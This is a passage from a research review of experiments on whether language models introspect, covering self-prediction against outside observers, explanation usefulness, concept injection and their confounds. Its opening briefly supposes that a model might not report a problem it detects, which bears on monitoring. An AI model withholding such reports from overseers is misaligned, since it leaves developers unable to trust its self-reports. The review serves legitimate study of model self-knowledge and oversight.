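Song and colleagues' definition suits a developer who is deciding whether to ask the model or use an outside monitor. The comparison should use a monitor the developer could deploy, with the access and computing budget it would have in practice. If the two are equally reliable, the monitor is probably the better choice, because the model might not report a problem it has detected.

Self-simulation may be useful when testing an agent's behavior directly would be expensive or dangerous. For example, a developer might ask an agent whether it would delete a production database in certain circumstances, and the answer can be useful whether or not the agent represents its own states. Internality matters more when the agent's text gives no sign of the state in question, such as an objective it has not yet acted on.

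Second-order computation matters most when someone claims that a model can monitor its own processing in general, or when decisions rely on its reports in untested situations. A threshold rule based on the length of the activations might detect every alteration in a laboratory but miss one that left their length unchanged.

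## Testing a model's self-knowledge against an outside observer

Under Song and colleagues' definition, a model introspects only if it has more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation. To test this, researchers can ask the model and an observer the same question about the model, then check both answers against what the model does. The result that matters is the margin:

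margin = accuracy of the model's answers about itself − accuracy of the observer's answers about the model

Nisbett and Wilson compared people with observers in the same way. With language models, researchers can also train the observer, choose how closely it resembles the model, and control exactly what input it receives.

### Models that predict their own answers

In 2024, *Looking Inward* made this comparison the main test of introspection in language models. It cites a smaller version from 2022, in which GPT-3-level models predicted whether they would answer factual questions correctly, with mixed but generally positive results. A typical question in the 2024 test asks the model what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer without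 writing out any reasoning. The researchers then give it the phrase in a separate conversation to see what it writes.

Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on six datasets left out of training.

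Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain both results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples, so more data didn't close the gap. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

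The self-trained models could also partly predict how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked for the second character of its answer, it should then say "a" 70% of the time. On such a task, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the observer's error was 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so neither model could have learned these frequencies directly from them.

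In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that could predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On prompts where this changed its answers, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. It had not been trained on questions about its new behaviour, so its predictions probably didn't come from a memorised self-description.

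The advantage was limited to simple questions. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. They may predict themselves by silently working out their answer, which they could do for one word but not for a whole review. The training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge. The observer was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence Llama's answer, with 76.5% accuracy against 74.5%. That question is much closer to what users want to know when they ask a model for its reasons.

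### The advantage of being similar

A model always resembles itself more than it resembles any observer, and this alone could help it predict its own answers better than the observer can. If Llama answers "Fuji" and GPT-4o answers "Everest", Llama will predict Llama correctly, but so would a near-copy of Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore asked whether a model predicts itself better than this similarity alone would explain.

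They tested 21 open models, including versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ slightly in grammar, a model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to them:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

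The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25, and the answers matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well. Answers matched the probabilities of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones, but being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. Song and colleagues got the same result when models chose between two possible next words, both in ordinary text and in nonsense.

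This is weaker evidence against introspection than it appears, because the questions were about English, not the model. A model with perfect access to its own probabilities might still answer by considering the grammar. The nonsense texts partly meet this objection, since they have no correct continuation, but the models answered those questions roughly at random. The study also didn't train the models to report on themselves, which *Looking Inward* had found necessary. And if a model predicts itself by silently computing its own answer, a nearly identical model could do the same, so equal accuracy doesn't show that either relied on public information alone.

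*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. It does not treat this advantage as proof of introspection.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated the *Looking Inward* comparison with questions about the causes of real behaviour. In one case, 26 of Gemma 3 27B's 30 explanations of a piece of code misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 explanations contained the error. They collected thousands of these experiments and trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. They trained each model on its own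 behaviour and, separately, on the other's, using 23,944 examples each time.

The observer did as well as the model in both directions. The two models come from different families, so similarity should have favoured the self-trained model, but it showed no advantage. This agrees with the *Looking Inward* result on hints, although some models trained to explain their own workings have done better than outside explainers.

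### How much an explanation helps someone predict the model

Mayne and colleagues use their pairs of real records to measure how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers. The observer, called the predictor, sees the model's answer about one heart patient and guesses the model's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

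NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 80% has an NSG of (.80 − .70) / (1 − .70) = .33, so it removes a third of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, covering medicine, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped overall, with an NSG of between 11% and 37% when averaged over five predictors. For GPT-5.2, predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. Explanations helped less on the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was only 6%, and Gemma 3 12B's made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30%.

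Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because no observer can perfectly predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. By questioning two of the models repeatedly, the researchers estimated that the highest possible NSG was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual scores were about 36% and 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but they didn't require any predictor to have guessed correctly without the explanation. In some cases, the explanation may have failed to help rather than misled the predictors.

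An explanation can also improve predictions without containing any special self-knowledge. The predictors tended to predict a changed answer when the patient's details changed. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Sensible medical reasoning from any source might have helped in the same way, by pointing out that a small difference in age often doesn't matter. Explanations also helped less when the predictor was already more accurate. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, from 65.0%, but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 4.8, from 79.4%.

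### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

To test whether it matters which model wrote the explanation, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used the top three models in each family.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Advantage in points |
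|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than the substitutes did, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. But the substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Predictors were about 72% accurate before reading any explanation, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG amounts to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per 100. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasoning that another capable model would also have given.

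Mayne and colleagues take the small remaining advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage might instead arise because a reasoning model can read the reasoning it wrote before answering, while the model that supplied the substitute explanation could read only its own. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the Gemma 3 models write no separate reasoning and still had an advantage. Theirs was the smallest, though, and fell to 0.8 points when the researchers included the weaker Gemma models. When the researchers switched off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and exchanged their explanations, the advantages were 3.4 and 8.9 points.

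Even with the separate reasoning switched off, some visible reasoning may remain, because the researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that comes first can guide the answer, so it could accurately describe the basis for that answer without any introspection. Repeating the comparison with only the explanations that came after the answer would rule this out.

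Shared habits of thought are harder to rule out. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised that the employee had joined recently, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The models disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly guessed a model's answer when they read its own explanation, and guessed wrong when they read the other model's. But GPT-5.2 could have produced its explanation just by stating its general beliefs about why people leave jobs. Those beliefs would influence both its prediction and its explanation, without the model observing how it reached the prediction.

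The choice of observer also favoured the self-explanations. Each substitute was another model's explanation of its own answer, not an attempt to explain the first model. An observer that had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's predictions might have noticed how heavily the model weighted time at the company. A sister model from the same family would also have been a tougher comparison. The swap test is therefore good evidence that an explanation's usefulness does not come entirely from general plausibility, but it does not support Mayne and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the explanations contain information no one could derive from the model's inputs and outputs.

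### Labels that the text gives away

Ji-An and colleagues also asked a model to predict labels computed from its own activations. The model read short first-person statements, some of them describing unethical acts. The researchers converted its activations for each statement into one of two labels, showed it labeled examples, and asked it to label new statements. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

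Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was relying only on the text of the statements. Some of the labels came from a probe trained to detect unethical acts. Any reader can see, without knowing anything about the model's activations, that "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" belongs in a different group from the same sentence with "loved".

To remove this clue, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still computed a label from the activations, but the label no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the statement. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

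Other labels in the original experiment came from the directions in which the activations varied most, and did not depend on any human category. For these labels, Singh and colleagues used a simple classifier as the observer. Its only input was the numbers that the model assigns to each token before the model's layers process them. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model.

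Singh and colleagues applied a similar control to an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model's knowledge conflicted with its input. For example, the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France but is given evidence that it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the activations favoured each city, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Two models did so with 42% to 54% accuracy. Singh's team trained classifiers that reached 50% to 57% from only the pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the evidence or any indication of a conflict. The team suspects that the classifiers relied on simple properties such as how common the names are. The comparison may have favoured the classifiers, since they trained on half of a 900-item dataset while the models had only 30 examples.

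These controls don't rule out that models have some access to their activations. The shuffled labels correspond to an arbitrary pattern among thousands of numbers, and a model with some access might still be unable to learn that pattern from a few examples.

### Ties at the floor and at the ceiling

If the model and the observer are equally accurate, that counts against the model having private information only if the model could have done better, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects could have on most of their ratings. A tie at chance meets this condition, provided that the model understood the question. A tie gives almost no evidence about access to private information when both are nearly perfect.

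In the sampling temperature experiments, models identified their own temperature no better than an outside observer did, and both performed near chance. Comșa and Shanahan had reported that Gemini could infer from its own sentence about elephants whether its temperature was high. Song and colleagues asked four newer models to write a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

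The researchers then gave the prompts and sentences to other models and asked them to guess the temperature. Neither the models that wrote the sentences nor the observers did better than chance, even though the researchers used only temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. The models were apparently judging how creative the sentence sounded. This is good evidence that they could not report their temperature, but weak evidence about other states, because the software applies the temperature only after the model has finished computing its scores.

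When accuracy is near its ceiling, researchers can make room for a model to show an advantage over an outside observer by choosing questions on which models differ. In the grammar study, Song, Mahowald and Hu dropped the sentence pairs that nearly all the models judged the same way, which left 294 of 1,048. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. On the full set of questions, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's too.

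When Ashuach and colleagues scored only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in all nine comparisons, but no advantage in mathematics. A plausible reason is that models have learned different facts, but the same calculations are hard for all of them.

This selection also puts the observer at a disadvantage, because anything the other model's activations indicate about its own success will be wrong about the first model on every one of these questions. The 5% therefore doesn't estimate the advantage on ordinary questions, although the mathematics result shows that the selection doesn't automatically produce an advantage. The probes also read the activations directly, so the experiment shows that the information is present but not that the model can report it.

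### How much the observer may see

Any model looks introspective when compared with a weak or poorly informed observer. Karvonen and colleagues used a much stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.8, which read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change another model's behaviour. Without training on that model, Opus did about as well as models trained on tens of thousands of examples of their own behaviour. Opus is much larger than Qwen3-8B, so this result does not show whether the small model has an advantage when both use the same amount of compute. But a developer who can use Opus has little reason to ask the small model instead.

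Giving the observer information from a model's activations does not always help. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus three tools that convert activations into verbal descriptions or answers, but none improved its predictions. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

A proposal published in August 2026 would extend the comparison to agents whose memory persists between sessions. The agent would predict its own future choices, such as whether it will refuse a request or give up a position under pressure. The experimenters would keep these predictions out of its memory, because an agent that could read them might act to fulfil them. The observers would receive more of the agent's history than the agent itself carries, so that it could not predict better than they do merely because they had less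 information. One of the observers should be a fresh copy of the same model, given the agent's transcripts, because the agent might predict better than a different model only because that model is less similar to it. Nobody had run the experiment when the proposal appeared.

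## Changing the internal state to see whether the report follows

Comparisons with an outside observer are hard to interpret when the conversation contains clues about the model's state. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the model's activations and leaving the text unchanged. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey describes concept injection, the version of this experiment that most later work copies.

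### How concept injection works

The experimenter first needs a vector that stands for a concept. Lindsey gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about bread", and the same prompt with other words in place of "bread", and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average for the other words leaves what is distinctive about this one:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

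In the test itself, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the reply, the software replaces the activations h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. On control trials the software adds nothing.

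Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before it mentioned the concept. The last condition excludes cases where a model notices the injection only by reading its own output. One reply failed because Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

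### About one success in five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With weaker injections, the models usually failed to detect the injected concept, and with stronger ones, the concept dominated the reply. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

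None of Anthropic's publicly available models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% would still have a 5% chance of giving none in 100 independent trials, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, which is still far below 20%. The 20% figure may be slightly too high because it comes from the best of many combinations of layer and strength, but a reworded prompt tried 50 times on Opus 4.1 gave 18%.

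When a model correctly identifies an injected concept, that validates only part of its reply. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with loudness and shouting, but also called it "overly intense". Lindsey can check the connection with loudness against the injected vector, but not the description of intensity, which may be an embellishment that the prompt encouraged.

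### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to judge what it meant to say. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled the answer, meaning he wrote it himself. If the answer was an unrelated word such as "bread", the model usually said in the next turn that it had been an accident. When he repeated the trials and injected the vector for the prefilled word as the model read the sentence, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often, and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind.

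Injecting the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right vector after the prefilled word. The model's answer therefore depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared. In the choice-blindness studies, experimenters swapped a photograph, and people then explained a choice they had not made. In this experiment, the experimenter also altered the internal record of the choice.

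It is less clear that the model consulted a record of its *intention*. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injected vector had not replaced the text. But the vector may have made the sentence seem partly about bread, and a word that fits its context looks deliberate.

In another experiment, Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. He measured how closely their activations pointed in the direction of the aquarium vector:

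similarity = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity was higher when the models were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to, and promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the trace disappeared by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the words the model wrote. These results concern the models' control of their internal states. The models did not report what they had been thinking about, so the experiment does not test self-reports.

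### The same test on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter Claude's activations, so they have used models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, 53.9% of Qwen's intelligible replies and 31.7% of Llama's claimed a detection. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

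In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped before asking about it. The model could still use the altered activations because the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The researchers began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

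| What the prompt contained | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" after injection |
|---|---|---|
| A description of concept injection | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The same description and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document, which also quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. These figures are average next-word probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which is the share of complete replies that both reported a detection and named the concept.

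Results with other prompts suggest that the model did not need accurate information about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared the prompts by balanced accuracy, the average of the "yes" rate after injection and the "no" rate without it. The accurate description with the document scored 70%. A false description, which said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, scored 84% with the same document. A vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient", with meaningless filler text, also scored 84%. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding the document to the accurate description lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The wording clearly has a large effect, but nobody has a good explanation for it.

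A signal can also appear in earlier layers but be missing from the final answer. Researchers can check for this with the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer. In Qwen-32B, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layer 60 of 64 and then fell sharply. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar rise and fall in their two models on trials where the final answer was "no".

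### Finding the altered sentence

A model can easily answer a yes-or-no question correctly for the wrong reason, so Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, asked Llama 3.1 8B a question with ten possible answers. The prompt listed ten short sentences, such as "The door opens slowly", and the researchers injected a vector at the tokens of one of them. The model had to complete the statement "The sentence with the injected thought is SENTENCE" with a number. The researchers ran each set of sentences ten times, with the injection at a different sentence each time, so neither the content of the sentences nor a preference for a certain number could produce a high score.

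The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections of strength 3 and 7, it identified the one with the stronger injection 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the injection was made after about the tenth layer.

This is strong evidence that a model's answer can depend on a hidden state in a specific way, because the text was identical in all ten versions. But a fairly simple mechanism could produce this result. If an injection makes the model attend more to one sentence, that sentence's number may become the most likely answer to almost any question about the list. Experimenters could test this by asking which sentence mentions an animal and checking whether the answer also moves towards the altered sentence.

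The two experiments may be measuring different abilities, which is another reason for caution. Llama 8B could locate and compare injections in early layers, but it showed no ability to do either two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth at which Lindsey got the best results with Claude.

### Masked introspection in eight smaller models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reports a much broader test on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara's software gives a model an ordinary benchmark question, alters one part of its computation, and asks it whether anything changed. The alteration need not involve a concept, and can, for example, set a component's output to zero, rescale it or add noise.

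Ferrara compares the reports with three baselines. Sham runs repeat the questions without altering anything, which exposes a model that always reports a change. Random alterations, adjusted to disrupt the output about as much as the real ones, test whether the reports reflect anything more specific than damage. An unaltered copy of the model answers the same questions from the visible text alone, which shows how much a reader could infer from that text.

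The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting half. Chance is .5. For plain yes-or-no answers, with H the share of altered runs that get a "yes" and F the share of sham runs that do,

AUROC = ½ + (H − F) / 2

Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was about .5007. For yes-or-no answers, that would mean one or two extra correct detections per thousand altered runs.

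The test could detect the ability when it was present. Ferrara trained one model to report this type of alteration, and in a test with new alterations it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Probes identified altered runs from the activations of two models without this training, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. The probe results are less surprising because the experimenter had put the signal there, and they do not show that the rest of the network could use it.

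Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every run that could be scored, but its stated confidence was lower when Ferrara had altered its internal state (AUROC .647). A model that always gives the same answer may lack access to the change, or it may have a habit of denial too strong for any signal to overcome. Pearson-Vogel's results make the second possibility credible for some models. The random alterations were properly matched in only one of the eight models, though this matters less for a null result than for a positive one.

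Ferrara's null results are evidence against treating injection detection as a general ability of language models. They do not contradict the positive results in larger models, because the models, alterations and questions all differ.

### A bias towards "yes"

Adding a vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues found exactly this in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the preference for "yes" by the difference between the scores, or logits, that the model gives the two answers:

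preference = logit(yes) − logit(no)

One strong injection raised the model's preference for "yes" by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost perfectly correlated (.999). Correcting for the model's usual preference for "no" had made its detection accuracy appear as high as 97.3%, but there was no sign of detection beyond the general shift toward "yes".

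Lindsey had anticipated this explanation and injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. Suppose the probability of "yes" starts at 1% on the injection question and .001% on a factual one. The same logit shift of 3.2 would raise the first to about 20% but the second only to about .025%, too little to notice in a few hundred replies. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls with obvious answers have the same weakness, since they also measure changes in probability.

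Lederman and Mahowald avoided this problem by examining the middle-layer logits of Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B. Injection raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" for the question about injected thoughts but lowered it for ordinary questions whose answer is "no". A general bias toward "yes" therefore explains Llama 8B's detections but not those of the two large models.

An injection might still cause a narrower bias, making models agree with any strange claim about altered minds. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Even at a layer and strength where it distinguished the two, it said "yes" to the question about hands 29% of the time and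 to the one about the cow in 16.3% of intelligible replies. It claimed an injected thought of its own more often than it agreed to either of these, and only the difference is evidence of detection.

### Greater uncertainty

An injection could also make a model less sure of every answer. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer can be measured by its entropy, where p is the probability of "yes":

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

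Entropy is zero when the model is certain of its answer and highest when it gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. A model that normally denies having injected thoughts would say "yes" more often if its entropy rose, even if it detected nothing. If higher entropy is the cause, rather than a bias towards "yes", the same injection should also make the model less confident when the right answer is "yes".

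Some results fit the prediction. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection changed the probability of "yes" on these by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under several prompts the change was larger than on the question about injection. On questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the probability was already near 50% and changed by at most 8 points. This explanation also predicts the lower confidence of Ferrara's altered Qwen model.

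But greater uncertainty can only push a probability towards 50%, and some detection rates are much higher. Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% when given the accurate description and the document. Even with no false alarms, that score requires an average probability of "yes" of at least 77% after an injection. Something besides uncertainty must have made the model more likely to answer "yes", although uncertainty could still explain many of the weaker effects.

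Pearson-Vogel's team also replaced the concept vector with random noise of the same length, which had almost no effect on the answers. If any disturbance were enough to raise entropy, the noise should have raised it too. But Ferrara points out that a random direction usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful direction of the same length. A fairer control would disrupt the model as much as the concept vector does.

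### When the vector supplies the word

Adding the vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question, as with "love" in Lindsey's example. If the model says "yes" for some other reason, this leakage can lead it to give the right name without having recognised anything.

Lindsey's requirement that the claim come before the word excludes the simplest cases. But an impulse to talk about bread might still lead the model to say "yes", because that answer lets it mention bread. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model had to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Either answer now let it mention bread, but Opus 4.1 still succeeded 18% of the time.

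Another control is to stop the injection before the reply begins. When Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, it reported injections almost as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Leakage during the reply therefore explains many of the correct names but few of the detections.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about the concept can persist after the injection stops. They gave Qwen-32B a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. A tendency to write "death" would not help the model choose the right number unless it also connected the word to that number. Under their best prompt, the logit lens recovered "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about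 the concept, out of a maximum of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

A lasting trace of the vector could produce this result, though random noise could not. If "death" is still active in the stored results, it may simply make the matching item on the list stand out. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection, and Pearson-Vogel's team accepts it. The team's own data also support it, because the prompt that led to the best identification produced detection no better than chance.

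### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something happened but can't access its content, so they guess. Their evidence includes the models' wrong guesses, which were unrelated to the injected concepts and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, an injection of "volcanoes" should sometimes produce "lava" or "mountain".

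The timing also suggests that Qwen said "apple" by default unless the continuing injection had time to push it towards the right word. In the settings examined most closely, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words of the reply and correct ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

They also changed identification and detection by different amounts by making the model say the injected word instead of "Ok" before the question. This raised Qwen's correct identifications by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detections by at most 11.4, and neither model gave any false alarms when the word appeared without an injection. A model that is guessing is more likely to be right if it names the word it has just said, such as "Bread", than if it names "apple".

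Lindsey's results contain similar signs. He asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining concept injection. Injections raised its "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Strong random vectors, which represent no known concept, led it to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials.

Under this explanation, the detection is real. Lederman and Mahowald compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people use a plausible theory to explain what introspection has not explained. The comparison suggests treating the two parts of a self-report separately, because "I notice something odd" may be informative even when "it is about apples" is a guess.

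### Sensitivity to anything unusual

In Lindsey's design, every trial with an altered state is also an unusual trial, so a model could succeed by responding to any irregularity. Singh and colleagues added a third type of trial to distinguish detecting an altered state from detecting an irregularity. They left the activations alone but began the prompt with a long passage telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it.

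When the only choices were "injected thought" and "nothing", several models mistook the passage for an injection. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with the passage. The answer choices partly caused this mistake, because the passage had steered the model toward a concept, so "nothing" was not a good answer either.

A second version therefore offered "manipulated prompt" as a third choice. With one of its two wordings, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

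| What the experimenters did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the passage | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model attributed real injections almost equally to the two kinds of manipulation. The answers were still somewhat informative, since the model chose "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after the passage. But results varied greatly between concepts, and with the other wording the model performed near chance. Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing".

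The last row of the table raises doubts about what the test measures. The manipulation there is a page of repetitive text about sushi at the start of the prompt. Any careful reader could identify it, but the model did so only 27.7% of the time. The model may not have understood the task, or may strongly prefer certain answers, and in either case its errors are weak evidence about its access to hidden states. The test would be more informative with a model that reliably recognised the passage but still confused it with an injection.

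In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues conclude only that success with two choices does not establish that a model is sensitive to changes in its activations in particular. They accept that training could probably teach models to tell the manipulations apart. They could not test Claude. In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a word while Claude models read an unrelated sentence, and the models could often both name the word and copy the sentence exactly. The models kept the injected word separate from the text, but the prompts did not ask them where the word had come from.

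### Shiller's re-examination

In December 2026, Derek Shiller reviewed a year of this research for Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare. In *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), he repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results several alternative explanations could account for. He also examined whether models answer wrongly because they have learned to deny that an AI has mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it.

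The conclusion depends partly on one's prior assumptions. Shiller assumes only that we should not presume current training is likely to produce introspection. Behaviour that other processes can also produce is then weak evidence of introspection. This approach is reasonable for the open models he could test. Someone who thought introspection was useful for predicting text, and therefore likely to develop, would need stronger evidence to abandon that view.

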